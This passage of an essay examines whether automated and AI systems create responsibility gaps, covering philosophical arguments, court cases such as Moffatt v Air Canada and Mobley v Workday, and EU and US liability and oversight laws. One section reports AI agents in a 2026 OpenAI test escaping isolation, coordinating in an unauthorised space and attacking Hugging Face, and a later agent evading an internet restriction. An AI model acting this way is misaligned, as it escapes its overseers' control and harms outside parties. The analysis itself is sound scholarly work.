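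The reply about risk also leaves a puzzle. Suppose two ministries buy the same badly tested program, and by luck only one ministry's use of it leads to an innocent claimant's eviction. If officials answer only for the risk they took, those in both ministries are equally to blame, and nobody seems to answer for the eviction itself. Many people find this hard to accept. But the same puzzle arises with two drunk drivers, one of whom gets home safely while the other kills a pedestrian, so it is not specific to learning machines.

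Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, accepted that there are limits to how well anyone can predict or explain what a learning robot does. They discussed how to shape policies for ascribing responsibility with those limits in mind. Treating the question partly as one of policy helps because a legislature can decide in advance who will pay for a robot's mistakes, even if no one is at fault, though it can't decide in the same way who deserves blame.

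Matthias has since emphasised power more. In a 2023 Irish Times interview, he argued that closing the gap would require taking on the big technology firms and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This is closer to Nissenbaum's complaint about ownership without liability than to his own 2004 argument, because a company that can ignore the rules may have had good control over its machine.

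### Would a gap matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that there is a gap. He argued that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons and imposing sanctions, and that these practices are flexible enough to apply to new kinds of machine. This challenges premise 3, because even if a program can't feel guilty, people can ask it to explain an output and correct it when it goes wrong.

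Correcting a program may be useful, but it is not much like blaming a person. Cooper and colleagues dislike the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it treats the algorithm as the accountable party, when accountability is about what people owe each other. The evicted claimant might learn something from a program's explanation, but she would get little from its apology, and she would have good reason to be angry if the ministry offered the program's apology in place of its own.

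Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asked those who believe in gaps to specify more exactly when gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them. The second request is aimed at premise 5. Matthias's own article contains a gap that seems harmless. A NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, and the vehicle falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. No one is responsible, and society bears the cost. If that is acceptable for a vehicle on Mars, a gap cannot be bad merely because no one is responsible.

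It may matter that no one is responsible because people take less care when nobody can blame them. Königs was not persuaded that the consequences would be so bad, and the law can give a company a reason to be careful by making it pay whether or not it was at fault. But this works only if the cost reaches the people who make the decisions. In Australia and Michigan the public paid the compensation, so the officials who had ignored the warnings lost nothing by it.

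Königs also rejected Sparrow's view that a gap would make a war unjust. On the law of war, Saxon (2016) warned in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that once weapons act too fast for people to supervise, prosecutors may be unable to prove that anyone had the state of mind a crime requires. He argued that states should also answer for the misuse of their weapons, so that victims would have someone to hold to account without courts convicting people unfairly or pretending that an officer intended what happened.

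John Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. In a tragic choice, every option seriously wrongs someone. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator may feel guilty for years, even if she chose as well as anyone could. If a machine made the choice, no human would have to bear that guilt. Danaher accepted that handing over such choices also has drawbacks.

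His argument does not help the benefits office, where the choice was not tragic. The claimant's payslips showed the right answer, and sparing the clerk some guilt would be a poor reason for not reading them. In an earlier paper, from 2016, Danaher described a danger he called the retribution gap. When a robot does serious harm, people will want someone punished, even if nobody deserves it. They may then pick a scapegoat, who is likely to be an operator like those in Elish's cases.

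Razmetaeva and Satokhina (2022), in *AI-Based Decisions and Disappearance of Law*, gave a more fundamental reason to worry. Following the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, they divided responsibility into attribution of an act to a culprit, retribution for the act, and compensation for the harm. They thought that AI decisions were leaving only compensation, with collective insurance replacing personal responsibility, and that this would make justice and law impossible. That is surely an exaggeration, since many countries have long had both compulsory motor insurance and courts that convict dangerous drivers. But they are right that compensation does not replace attribution and retribution. Many sub-postmasters have received compensation and still want to know who decided to go on prosecuting them.

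### A test for responsibility voids

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who are also philosophers, thought the whole discussion needed a more exact test. Thompson had written that it was difficult "even in principle" to find who was responsible for what a government does. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, called such conclusions too quick. Their later article, *Voids or Fragmentation* (2017), defines a responsibility void as an outcome that results from several people's actions but for which none of them is responsible. A person is responsible for an outcome if she meets three conditions:

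- *Agency*: she could plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- *Causal relevance*: what she did was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring the outcome about.
- *Opportunity to avoid*: she could reasonably have done something else that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

Suppose five committee members all vote for a harmful plan that needs only three votes. All five helped to cause the result, because any three votes were enough and each vote is a necessary part of some group of three. Each member therefore meets the condition about causes, even though she can truthfully offer the common excuse that the plan would have passed without her.

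The avoidance condition compares probabilities. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability, given what a person justifiably believed, that her doing *a* would help to cause the harm. She had an opportunity to avoid contributing if she did *a* when she could reasonably have done *b*, and *p*(*b*) was lower than *p*(*a*). This holds even if she could not have prevented the harm.

In the benefits office, suppose three flags in every hundred confuse two people with the same name and date of birth, and comparing addresses would catch two of the three. The clerk has a 0.03 chance of helping to make a false accusation if she sends a letter without looking, and a 0.01 chance if she compares the addresses first. So she had an opportunity to avoid it, if she knew about the namesakes or should have known. If nobody had told her and she had no reason to suspect a problem, the test excuses her. It does not excuse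 a manager who read the warning in the manual and still demanded forty letters a day.

In another version of the case, nobody is responsible. The program matches tax numbers as well as names and dates of birth, the manager has set no target, and the clerk opens every file. But a storage fault that no reasonable check would have caught has changed one digit in a tax record, so another woman's wages appear under the claimant's number.

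| Person | Ordinary case | Case with the storage fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Could have made the program match tax numbers too | Already did so |
| Manager | Could have lowered the target and required a check | Already gave the clerk time to check |
| Clerk | Could have compared the addresses, if she knew of the risk | Checked the file and found that everything agreed |
| Who is responsible for the false letter? | The vendor, the manager and perhaps the clerk | None of them |

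All three people had agency and helped to cause the letter. But given what they justifiably believed, none of them had an alternative that seemed less likely to end in a false accusation. Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void, because it depends on false beliefs that people had good reason to hold. It ends as soon as the claimant sends in her payslips. Anyone who then refuses to read them is responsible for what happens next, including the loss of her flat.

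Another of their examples is less convincing. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and each must choose between two equally likely places. They choose differently. By then neither can improve the odds, so the test finds neither of them responsible for the failure to meet. But either could have telephoned the day before to agree on a place. Organisations often fail in the same way, as when a vendor and a ministry each leave a safety check to the other. An apparent responsibility void may disappear once we consider what people could have done earlier.

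The test is idealised, and in their formal work Braham and van Hees assume that every alternative was reasonable. Someone who applies it to the clerk must still decide whether it was reasonable to expect her to risk her job. Braham and van Hees also consider only individuals, although some philosophers hold the organisation responsible when no individual is. Devitt holds armies responsible in this way but acknowledges the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame.

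In their main result, Braham and van Hees prove that no way of making decisions can rule out both voids and what they call fragmentation unless it gives one person the power to force any outcome. Fragmentation occurs when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee is tied between Alice and Ben, who are both theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician, and the chair chooses Ben. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a theorist but not of a man, while a member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the hiring of a man but not of a theorist.

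Fragmentation probably describes the original benefits case better than a void does. The vendor is responsible for the weak matching rule, the manager for the haste and the clerk for sending this letter unchecked. When the claimant asks who did this to her, she gets three partial answers, and each person correctly adds that the rest was not their doing. To her it looks as if no one is responsible. Braham and van Hees think that avoiding voids usually means accepting fragmentation, and that we should accept it because a void would let culpable managers off altogether.

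### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. These agents are language-model programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. They were supposed to be isolated during the test, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a place nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

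OpenAI contained the agents, published a technical report and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It therefore treated controlling its agents as its own job. That is not quite an admission of blame, since a company can correct a problem that was nobody's fault or accept responsibility because its customers expect it to.

Nissenbaum's view fits the case well. For several days the victim knew it had been attacked, but OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own agents. The people who could be to blame are those who designed the test, tried to isolate the agents, monitored them or approved the arrangement, and the 700 agents do not add to their number. A statement by the company as a whole does not identify which of these people was at fault.

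This case is the hardest one for the argument that there is a gap. Premise 2 looks plausible here, because it would have been very hard to predict that hundreds of agents would work together in this way. Premise 1 looks much weaker, because OpenAI could foresee the kind of harm, if not the particular victim. It was testing the agents' ability to break into computers, and it had tried to isolate them, which makes sense only if someone thought they might otherwise do damage outside.

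Matthias could answer that OpenAI took every reasonable precaution and was unlucky. Under Braham and van Hees's test, that answer holds only if nobody could reasonably have chosen a safer arrangement. OpenAI strengthened its controls afterwards, which suggests that a safer arrangement was possible, although missing controls are easier to see after an attack. Tigard's proposal offers Hugging Face little, because retraining the agents would not explain why OpenAI had failed to contain them. Danaher's defence of some responsibility gaps does not apply, because nobody faced a tragic choice.

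In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run, paused other work with its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Even if nobody was to blame in July, it would be much harder to say that of September, because by then everyone involved knew an agent could get out.

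## Do courts and legislatures accept the system as an excuse?

Unlike a philosopher, a judge can't leave open whether anyone is responsible for a machine's mistake, because at the end of a case either the defendant pays or the victim bears the loss. But the judge's question is easier in one way, since liability does not require moral fault.

### "The system did it by itself"

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flying to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, but he actually had to apply before he flew. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that he should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. Moffatt went to the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and in February 2024 it ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02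 in damages and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal replied that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Companies are generally liable for what their employees tell customers at work, so Air Canada would also have had to pay if a person on its telephone line had given the same answer.

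The case is famous but has limited value as a precedent. Decisions of a small-claims tribunal do not bind other courts, and the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that an employee represented the airline and that apparently nobody gave evidence about what the chatbot was or who had designed it. The tribunal still found the airline negligent. According to another firm, Lerners, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false or misleading information, and that he relied on it and lost money. He could do this without finding out who had failed to check the chatbot's answers.

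California has banned the excuse. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor signed that October, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The ban took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

The banned argument resembles an established one. A builder who leaves a ladder in a garden may not be liable if a burglar uses it to break into the house next door, because the burglar freely chose to commit the crime. A company that blamed an autonomous program would be treating the program like the burglar.

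However, no company is known to have won a case this way, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which gives Moffatt's case as its example of an attempt. It quotes a BBC report that the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but those words were the tribunal's description of the airline's argument. The law firm Baker Botts thinks the new law only states what courts would probably have decided anyway. The law's supporters wanted to spare victims years of litigation over the point.

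Two business groups, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify what defendants could still argue. The final text leaves open:

- any other affirmative defence, including evidence about *causation*, for example that the claimant would have lost her flat anyway;
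- evidence about *foreseeability*, for example that no careful developer could have expected the error;
- evidence about the *comparative fault* of others, for example that the ministry ignored a warning in the manual.

The claimant must also still prove every element of her case.

The defence of unforeseeability matters most for machines that learn. A developer can no longer argue in a Californian court that its model caused the harm by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. This is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. But it is a narrower excuse than the banned one, because it depends on what a careful developer should have expected, and it weakens with each similar accident.

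A different danger is that developers can still blame other people under AB 316, as Tesla blamed the driver in the Key Largo case. If the victim of a benefits error sued the vendor, the vendor's lawyers could not argue that the program had accused her autonomously, but they could argue that a clerk had sent the letter without opening the file. The law would not eliminate Elish's moral crumple zone, although a jury would at least also hear about the developer's conduct.

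The law may also not cover many simple programs. It applies to systems that can "infer" from their input how to generate outputs, and a rule that divides annual income by 26 arguably does not infer anything. But a defendant would probably fail if they argued that such a simple rule had acted autonomously.

Utah has a similar ban aimed mainly at chatbots. Under the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter of the state code that was amended in 2026, a business accused of breaking the consumer protection laws cannot use as a defence the fact that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act". The Salt Lake Tribune's *Are you human* (2024) reported that when legislators first considered the rule, the head of the state's commerce department told them, "You can't use AI as a defense". The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 256*, passed in 2026,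 takes the same approach to defamation.

Utah's consumer rule applies only to systems that simulate human conversation and produce unscripted replies. It would cover a chatbot like Air Canada's if the replies were unscripted, but not the benefits program. The rule removes one defence but, unlike California's law, does not list those that remain. The underlying consumer laws still determine what the state must prove.

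### "We only supplied a score"

A credit agency has a better excuse than Air Canada had, because it doesn't make the final decision. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others with similar characteristics. When OQ asked what information it held on her, SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its method. It withheld the details as a trade secret and said that it only sent information to its clients, who made the decisions.

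The answer mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If only the lender decided, SCHUFA could produce scores automatically without having to comply with Article 22.

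The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, rejected that reading. The judges held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the client "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

The judges also worried that OQ would be unable to get an explanation if SCHUFA's score did not count as a decision. She could not demand one from SCHUFA. She could demand one from the bank, but the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. Each company could truthfully refer her to the other. The judges called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and closed it by treating the score as the decision.

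Such scoring is therefore forbidden unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The judges left it to the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring was such a law, so the ruling did not itself end SCHUFA's scoring.

Its weakness is that it depends on what the client does with the score. If a bank treats the score as one consideration among many, the agency may have made no decision, even though it ran the same program on the same data. An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore has some reason not to find out how heavily its clients rely on its scores.

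In the benefits office, the clerk must send a letter for every flag, so the ministry would struggle to argue that she, and not the program, made the decision. But a government can use the exceptions more easily than a credit agency can, because it can ask parliament for a law that authorises automated fraud checks. Such a law would have to let the claimant explain her side to a person and challenge the result. These rights may help her more than a ban would if she has payslips that disprove the accusation.

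A person also needs to know the reason for a decision to challenge it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It said it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, and claimed trade secrecy protected the rest.

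An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already met its obligation. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in February 2025 that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it had reached about her. The agency had to describe the procedure it had actually used, in terms she could follow, and a formula or a list of every step would not meet that requirement. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

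They also held that a system's complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain. This ruling directly addresses Weizenbaum's worry about programs that nobody understands, because a company that uses a system it cannot explain breaks the law. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid such systems, or at least to find out how they work before using them. But the duty does not make an incomprehensible system easier to explain, and a company might be tempted to give a simple explanation that is not quite true. CK's case shows why that matters, since the explanation she received seemed to contradict the result.

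The judges also stopped companies from settling the matter by invoking trade secrets. A company must show the material it considers secret to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. The judges ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. But CK had waited more than five years since her first victory, in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year. Few people would persist that long, so the right may help them mainly by changing what companies do before anyone complains.

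### "We only used a tool", "we only sold one"

The US District Court for the Northern District of California is considering a similar excuse in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties who has a disability, applied for jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He alleges that the software discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was not his employer and had only provided a tool that applied the employers' own criteria.

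According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, Judge Rita Lin asked at a hearing in May 2024 who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold software that rejected everyone who had attended a historically black college. Neither the vendor nor the employer might be liable, because an employer who knew nothing about the filter could say that it had not meant to discriminate, and the vendor could say that it had not hired or rejected anyone.

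American discrimination laws define an employer to include the employer's agents. In July 2024 Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was its customers' agent, because they had handed it their "traditional function" of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interview, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday* quotes her as saying that, on Mobley's account, the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

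Treating the vendor as an agent doesn't release the employer, since people who act through an agent are normally liable for what the agent does on their behalf. An employer that blames the tool is then in much the same position as one that blames a recruiter. The theory doesn't extend to a company that sells a spreadsheet, even if an employer uses it to sort applicants, because the company hasn't taken over the employer's hiring. The court will have to decide whether Workday's product is closer to a spreadsheet or a recruiter.

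Lin has not yet decided whether the software discriminated. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to pursue the age claims on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test at that stage as a low bar. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release by Mobley's lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks.

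That June she again refused to dismiss most of the claims, as the Global Payroll Association's *[US] Judge denies Workday's application to dismiss hiring bias allegations* (2026) reports. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not cover its screening of people outside the state for jobs elsewhere. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that Lin thought the law could still apply to what the company did at its California headquarters. The law firm Duane Morris stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits. More than three years after suing, Mobley has established only that a vendor may have to answer discrimination claims.

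SCHUFA and Workday offered nearly the same excuse, but the European judges asked how much the client relied on the score, while Judge Lin asked whether the client had handed over part of its job. The American approach seems better suited to the benefits office, where the vendor wrote the matching rule the ministry ordered and a ministry official chose to act on every match. The vendor could argue fairly convincingly that its program did only what the contract specified, but the ministry could not use that argument because it wrote the contract.

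### "No one was at fault"

Sometimes a company admits that its product caused the harm but says that it took all reasonable care. That is a good defence in a negligence case but not under strict liability, where the victim has to prove that the product was defective and injured her, but not that anyone was careless.

Suppose a company sells 10,000 medical devices and, despite careful testing, a software defect injures five patients, each of whom loses €100,000. If the company is liable only for negligence, it pays nothing and the patients bear the whole €500,000. Under strict liability the company pays, and can recover the money by adding €50 to the price of each device. The patients are compensated without anyone having to blame an engineer who did nothing wrong. The company also has a reason to look for ways to prevent such injuries that cost less than the compensation.

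The European Union has applied strict liability to defective products since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The EU settled this in 2024 by adopting a revised Product Liability Directive that includes software and AI systems. The new rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but not to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

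A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale, so a manufacturer can't escape liability simply because the machine learned the dangerous behaviour later, as Matthias's robot dog learned to gallop. But the manufacturer can generally defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Some of the responsibility gap survives even under strict liability, but it is much smaller than the one Matthias described, because the test is what anyone could have discovered, not what this manufacturer foresaw.

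The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. Once a victim has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The manufacturer may then try to rebut the presumption. In the Horizon cases, by contrast, English criminal courts presumed that the computer worked.

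The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, so it protects people such as a patient overdosed by a machine like the Therac-25. It does not cover purely financial losses such as stopped benefits, or treat discrimination as damage in itself. The evicted claimant is therefore not the kind of person it protects, though she might have a claim if the eviction made her clinically ill. She would then need to persuade a court that a program for matching tax records was unsafe. Mobley could not use the directive to recover wages from a job he never got, and most sub-postmasters' losses would also fall outside it.

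The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022 that might have helped such people. The AI Liability Directive would have left national rules on fault in place but made it easier to sue under them. If a victim showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that this breach led to the AI system's harmful output. The proposal covered organisations that used AI as well as those that built it, and was not limited to the kinds of harm covered by the product rules. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

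Strict liability covers people injured by defective software, but people whose benefit claims or job applications a system wrongly rejects must rely on data protection law, discrimination law and their own country's rules on proving fault.

### Is it enough that the organisation pays?

All these rules hold organisations responsible, but none requires them to say who decided to use the system, ignored a warning or set the target. Even the right to an explanation covers only how the system used a person's data. The evicted claimant could learn that the program had matched her name and date of birth with someone else's without learning that a manager wanted forty letters a day.

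One can argue that this is enough. Victims usually need money or a corrected decision long before anyone could establish who was to blame. The organisation chose the system, is best placed to improve it, and can discipline careless staff. A rule that required a culprit might also lead to the wrong one, because the letter carries the clerk's name rather than the minister's. California's legislators relied on a version of this argument when they wrote that the risk of liability motivates companies to test and monitor their systems.

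That last claim depends on victims suing. Suppose the ministry sends 10,000 letters a year, or forty per working day, and the system saves it €5 million. If 3% of the letters are false and each false letter does €20,000 of harm, the total harm is €6 million. If the ministry had to pay for all of it, it would lose €1 million a year and would have to fix or abandon the program. But if only one victim in ten sues successfully, the ministry pays €600,000 and is still €4.4 million better off. People who have just lost their income are not especially likely to sue, so the ministry could rationally keep accusing 300 innocent people a year.

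Another argument that payment is not enough is that victims want to know who was responsible. Air Canada could pay Moffatt C$812 without anyone explaining who had let the chatbot give wrong answers, and few people would mind, but sub-postmasters who went to prison reasonably object when nobody explains who was at fault. An official who ignored a warning may also be promoted to run a larger system if the judgment against his ministry doesn't mention him.

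Both arguments are right, but about different cases. When a careful organisation causes harm through an error that nobody could reasonably have caught, nobody is to blame, and compensation does nearly everything the law can usefully do. But compensation doesn't establish whether someone knew about the error and let it continue. Where someone did, that is the most important fact in the case, and a judge who can award damages without it has little reason to look for it. Establishing it takes a different kind of proceeding, such as a public inquiry, a disciplinary case or a prosecution.

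Criminal law does deal with individuals, but mainly those who meant to do wrong. Under *Utah § 76-2-107* (2024), a person can be guilty of an offence if he "intentionally prompts" a generative AI system to commit it. The manager in the benefits office only set a target, and if the claimant wins her case, the ministry will pay her and he may never have to explain it.

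## Does putting a person in charge of the final decision solve the problem?

Human review of an automated decision protects the claimant only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to change the result. The benefits office already has a reviewer, and the false accusation still went out under her name. Legislators worried about automated decisions often require human review, but the latest laws only partly ensure that these conditions are met.

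### What the rules require

Under the EU's AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. When certain systems identify someone from biometric data such as a face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this check for the police and border authorities.

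Making people aware of automation bias may not help much, since explaining the errors beforehand only partly helped the students in Skitka's experiment. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on developers, because both a system's design and the context of its use cause the bias. The vendor in the benefits case could put a warning on the clerk's screen, but only her manager could lower the target of forty letters a day. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time per case and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

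These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes granting and reclaiming public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, a program that only matches names and dates of birth might be too simple to count as AI.

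California's rule is narrower but more specific. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision, and if that person can't, the employer may not use the output. The employee must also receive a notice that discloses the employer's primary reliance on the system, confirms that a person corroborated the output and names someone to contact (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). An earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring and promotion.

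The California law removes the excuse that the computer fired someone, but it has two weaknesses. It doesn't define "primarily", so an employer can avoid the corroboration and notice requirements by claiming that the score was one factor among several. It also lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty time clock records that an employee was absent, a manager who checks its records will find that they match the system's output.

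### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green made two objections. The first was that people mostly can't do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and are poor at telling which is which. The second was that the policies make matters worse by giving a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a program it would otherwise struggle to defend, because it can promise that an official will check the results. If the program then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

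A wrongful arrest in Detroit illustrates the second objection. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software wrongly matched a still from a shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. The printout carried a warning that the match was only a lead, not grounds for arrest. The police chief later blamed sloppy detective work. The work was poor, but his explanation left out the decision to give detectives a tool that often picked the wrong person.

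More recent evidence supports the first objection. In an experiment reported by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests that some reviewers fail to correct a system because they do not think correcting it is their job.

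Reviewers also have too little time. When the Financial Times asked Green in 2025 about human oversight of systems such as Gmail's spam protection, he said that overseers "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Suppose a reviewer must handle 500 cases in an eight-hour day. Even without breaks, she has less than 58 seconds for each. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, it makes ten errors. If she catches 30% of them, she stops three and approves the other seven. The 30% is an assumption, but the students in Skitka's flight task did only slightly better, rejecting about a third of the computer's wrong instructions.

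She may also overturn outputs that were right, which the usual case for human review ignores.

| Reviewer | Errors that go out | Correct outputs she overturns | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Catches 30% of errors and overturns nothing else | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Catches 30% of errors and overturns 1% of correct outputs | 7 | About 5 | About 12 |

In general, if the system errs at rate *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct outputs, she reduces the number of wrong decisions only when *ce* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*). In this example, she adds more errors than she removes if she wrongly overturns more than three of the 490 correct outputs. The more accurate the system is, the harder it is for a hurried person to improve on it.

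The two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm, so the total number of mistakes isn't enough to show which row is best. A clerk who drops a true accusation costs the ministry some money, while one who sends a false accusation may cause a family to lose its home. An office could reasonably prefer the twelve mistakes in the last row to the ten in the first, but it would have to say so and give the clerk instructions that favour the claimant.

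### Can people do better than this?

A human reviewer can sometimes catch a system's errors. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on call workers who used a risk score to screen reports of possible child maltreatment. The software accidentally produced some faulty scores. The workers were generally influenced by the scores, but they made reasonable choices about which faulty ones to overrule. They had taken the calls themselves, so they had information about each case that the program lacked. A call worker who hears a frightened neighbour has some basis for doubting a low score, whereas a benefits clerk who sees only a flag and has no time to open the file does not.

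This is a good reply to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all, but it also shows how much reviewers need from the job. If checking a flag properly takes ten minutes, one person can check 48 a day, and the ministry would need 11 reviewers for 500 cases a day. An office that automated to cut staff is unlikely to hire them.

Green's second objection is harder to test, because nobody can know which programs a government would have abandoned if it couldn't promise human review. The objection may also overstate how much governments need that promise to make a program look respectable, since Australia and Michigan ran Robodebt and MiDAS with little or no human checking. Michigan later reversed a smaller share of the fraud findings that involved a person than of the fully automated ones, which suggests that even poor review may have spared some claimants.

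Besides catching errors, a person can listen to a claimant, explain the decision, and notice that a letter will arrive the week after a funeral. She doesn't need to be better than the program at detecting fraud to do any of this. But a clerk with 58 seconds can't do these things either, so they are a reason to give clerks fewer cases and a poor defence of the review that most offices provide.

### A second per claim

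In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had been approving denials without opening patients' files. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compared the treatment on each bill with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If the two did not match, a company doctor could reject the claim along with many others. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the reviewer in the example would finish her 500 cases in ten minutes.

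Cigna replied that the system used simple sorting to speed up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It added that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" and that its decisions about the plaintiffs' claims had violated the federal law on employee benefits.

What the doctors added to PxDx matters more than whether it is an algorithm. The doctor's signature is unnecessary if matching codes is enough to reject a claim fairly, and if a fair rejection requires medical judgement, 1.2 seconds is too short to exercise it. Cigna's point about timing is partly valid, since rejecting a bill is less serious than refusing an operation, but the patient may still have to pay.

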